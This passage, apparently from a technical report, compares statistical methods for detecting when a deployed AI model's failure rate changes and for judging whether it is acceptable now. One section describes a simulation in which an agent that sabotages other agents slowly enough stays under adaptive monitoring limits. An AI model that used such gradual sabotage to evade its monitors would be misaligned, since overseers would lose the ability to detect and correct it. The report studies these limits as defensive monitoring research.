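where $L_t$ is the likelihood ratio of the latest batch. (Taking logarithms gives the running total described in the first section.) After any number of days with five bad answers, $M$ is 0.21. Three days with ten bad answers then raise it to 7.1, 50 and 354, so with an alarm at 200 the chart detects the fault on the third day.

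The closely related Shiryaev–Roberts chart replaces $\max(M_{t-1},1)$ with $M_{t-1}+1$, as if a new gambler with one unit joined at every batch and the chart tracked the gamblers' total wealth. Shin and colleagues extend both charts to other kinds of bet, including some that require only known upper and lower bounds on the scores. They illustrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers' results, assuming only that the basketball team won or lost each game by under 80 points. Their method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

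With an alarm threshold of $1/\alpha$, these detectors run for at least $1/\alpha$ observations on average before a false alarm. This guarantee is weaker than the betting test's, because a detector that runs long enough will usually raise a false alarm eventually.

The guarantee also requires no calibration data. Li compared the betting test with Page–Hinkley, a CUSUM-type method, after calibrating Page–Hinkley's threshold on 60 streams without any change. Page–Hinkley controlled false alarms but detected a real, subtle change of judge in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other. The betting test detected it in at least 97% and 83% of runs, respectively.

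A CUSUM tracks the evidence for a change from good to bad. Gandy and Lau's simulation showed that it either stays high long after the fault has gone or, if it restarts at each alarm, stops signalling during the fault. An operator could start a second chart after an alarm to look for a change from bad to good. In the example, this chart would signal on the fourth good day, but like Ross's recursion, it could indicate a full recovery when a patch has only partly worked.

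Bayesian online change-point detection (Adams and MacKay) tracks the run length, the time since the last change. In the earlier example, where the faulty patch arrived before day 31 and the rollback before day 41, the correct run length is ten days on both day 40 and day 50, but the model is bad on day 40 and acceptable on day 50. The operator can also compare the estimated failure rate since the last change with a limit. This does test whether the model is acceptable now, but each new run starts without information from the reference, so recognising a return to normal takes more data than with Ross's filter. Methods that check a model's identity are even less informative about acceptability. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), for example, tests only whether the model's parameters have changed.

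### When normal behaviour keeps changing

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that the central question for a deployed system is "Has the system's behavior changed?" Xie notes that real conversations aren't independent samples, because users react to earlier answers and the documents a model retrieves change over time. Betting tests can handle this dependence if each bet is fair given everything that came before. The filters in this report assume that results are independent once the failure rate is known, so they are safer with separate test prompts than with live traffic. Xie adds that after detecting a change, an operator may have to suspend old guarantees and rebuild them.

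Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) demonstrate in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* that rebuilding the reference has its own danger. They simulated five AI agents that questioned one another and remembered the answers, some of which changed over time. A control chart with fixed limits raised repeated alarms only because the agents were learning. Limits based on the latest 200 steps mostly avoided these false alarms.

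Helm and colleagues then made one agent start giving useless replies. The adaptive chart detected the change when it took place over 10 steps. When it took place over 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with the system and it raised few alarms, while the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed lower. They prove that a saboteur that acts slowly enough can always do up to a certain amount of damage without crossing adaptive limits, and conjecture that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss slow sabotage.

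The chart measures how much the system has changed, not whether the change is good. An operator who can score accuracy against an absolute limit may avoid much of this problem, since learning raises accuracy and sabotage lowers it. Scoring accuracy is harder in an open system where nobody knows the right answers.

### Does the posterior need an error guarantee?

A frequentist would object that the current-status probability offers no protection if the statistical model behind it is wrong. Ross accepts this, so he calibrates the alarm threshold by simulation.

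Calibration restores control of false alarms only if the reference data came from an acceptable model and real acceptable behaviour resembles the simulations. Even then, it controls the false alarm rate only on average over the plausible reference rates, so the operator will get more false alarms than planned if the true reference rate is at the high end of that range.

A wrong bet is less harmful than a wrong prior, because it slows detection without adding false alarms. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes a bettor who puts the chance of an outcome at 80% when it is really 55%. If they bet against the hypothesis that the chance is 50%, they typically lose about 14% of their wealth per round, even though that hypothesis is false.

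But betting tests can also depend on the reference rate. Suppose a gambler bets on a 2% failure rate against a reference rate of 1%, estimated from 50 bad answers in 5,000, and checks after every answer. The true acceptable rate could still be 1.3%, in which case the chance of an eventual false alarm is about 37% instead of under 5%. Richter and colleagues avoid this problem by running the baseline model alongside the current one. Testing against an absolute limit also avoids it, because the operator chooses the limit instead of estimating it.

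A Bayesian could also reply that an operator needs to know the probability that the model is acceptable after an alarm, which requires a prior as well as the guarantee. If one update in a hundred is harmful, and the test catches it but also flags 5% of harmless ones, about five alarms in six will be false. The guarantee is more useful when two parties disagree about the prior. A provider and a regulator could agree on a limit and an error rate, and accept the test's result whatever each expected.

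### Choosing and combining the methods

The figures in this table come from the 500-prompt example where it applies:

| Question | Method | What the operator needs | Rough amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the new version behave differently from the old one? | Paired betting test | Both versions | Hundreds of prompts for a broad shift, about 1,800 for a rise from 1% to 2% |
| Is the new version better, worse or about the same? | SOLD | Both versions, a judge and human reviewers | Fewer labels with a more accurate judge |
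| Does this version meet the limit? | Reversed betting test | One unchanging version | About 1,000 answers for a 1% rate and a 2% limit |
| Has behaviour gone bad since monitoring began? | CUSUM or e-detector | A reference or limit | Three daily batches for a doubled rate |
| When did behaviour last change? | Bayesian online change-point detection | Regular batches and a prior on changes | Several batches after the change |
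| Is the model acceptable now, after faults and repairs? | Switching filter | A reference with at least 50 bad answers, priors and preferably a release log | About three daily batches in each direction, fewer with a log |
| Is a drifting rate within its limit now? | Drift filter | A limit and an assumed speed of drift | Regular batches |
| Has the provider changed the model? | Endpoint change detector | Public access | Small, frequent requests |

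A developer can use a betting test at each release and the filter between releases. Before launch, the new and old versions answer the same fresh prompts, and the developer stops the test as soon as the result is clear. The new version's answers then go into the filter as the first batch for that version. Stopping early doesn't distort the filter, because Bayes' rule depends on the answers, not on why the developer stopped. The developer should enter only the answers, because adding the test's verdict would count the same evidence twice.

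For example, the risky fine-tune in the section on release logs lowered the probability of acceptable behaviour from 99% to 79%. If the new version gave ten bad answers in 1,000 during the release test, the filter would raise the probability back to about 99% before any user saw it. Daily batches would then update the estimate. If a fault later led to a rollback, the developer could use the reversed test to decide when to close the incident, and start a new release test for the next patch.
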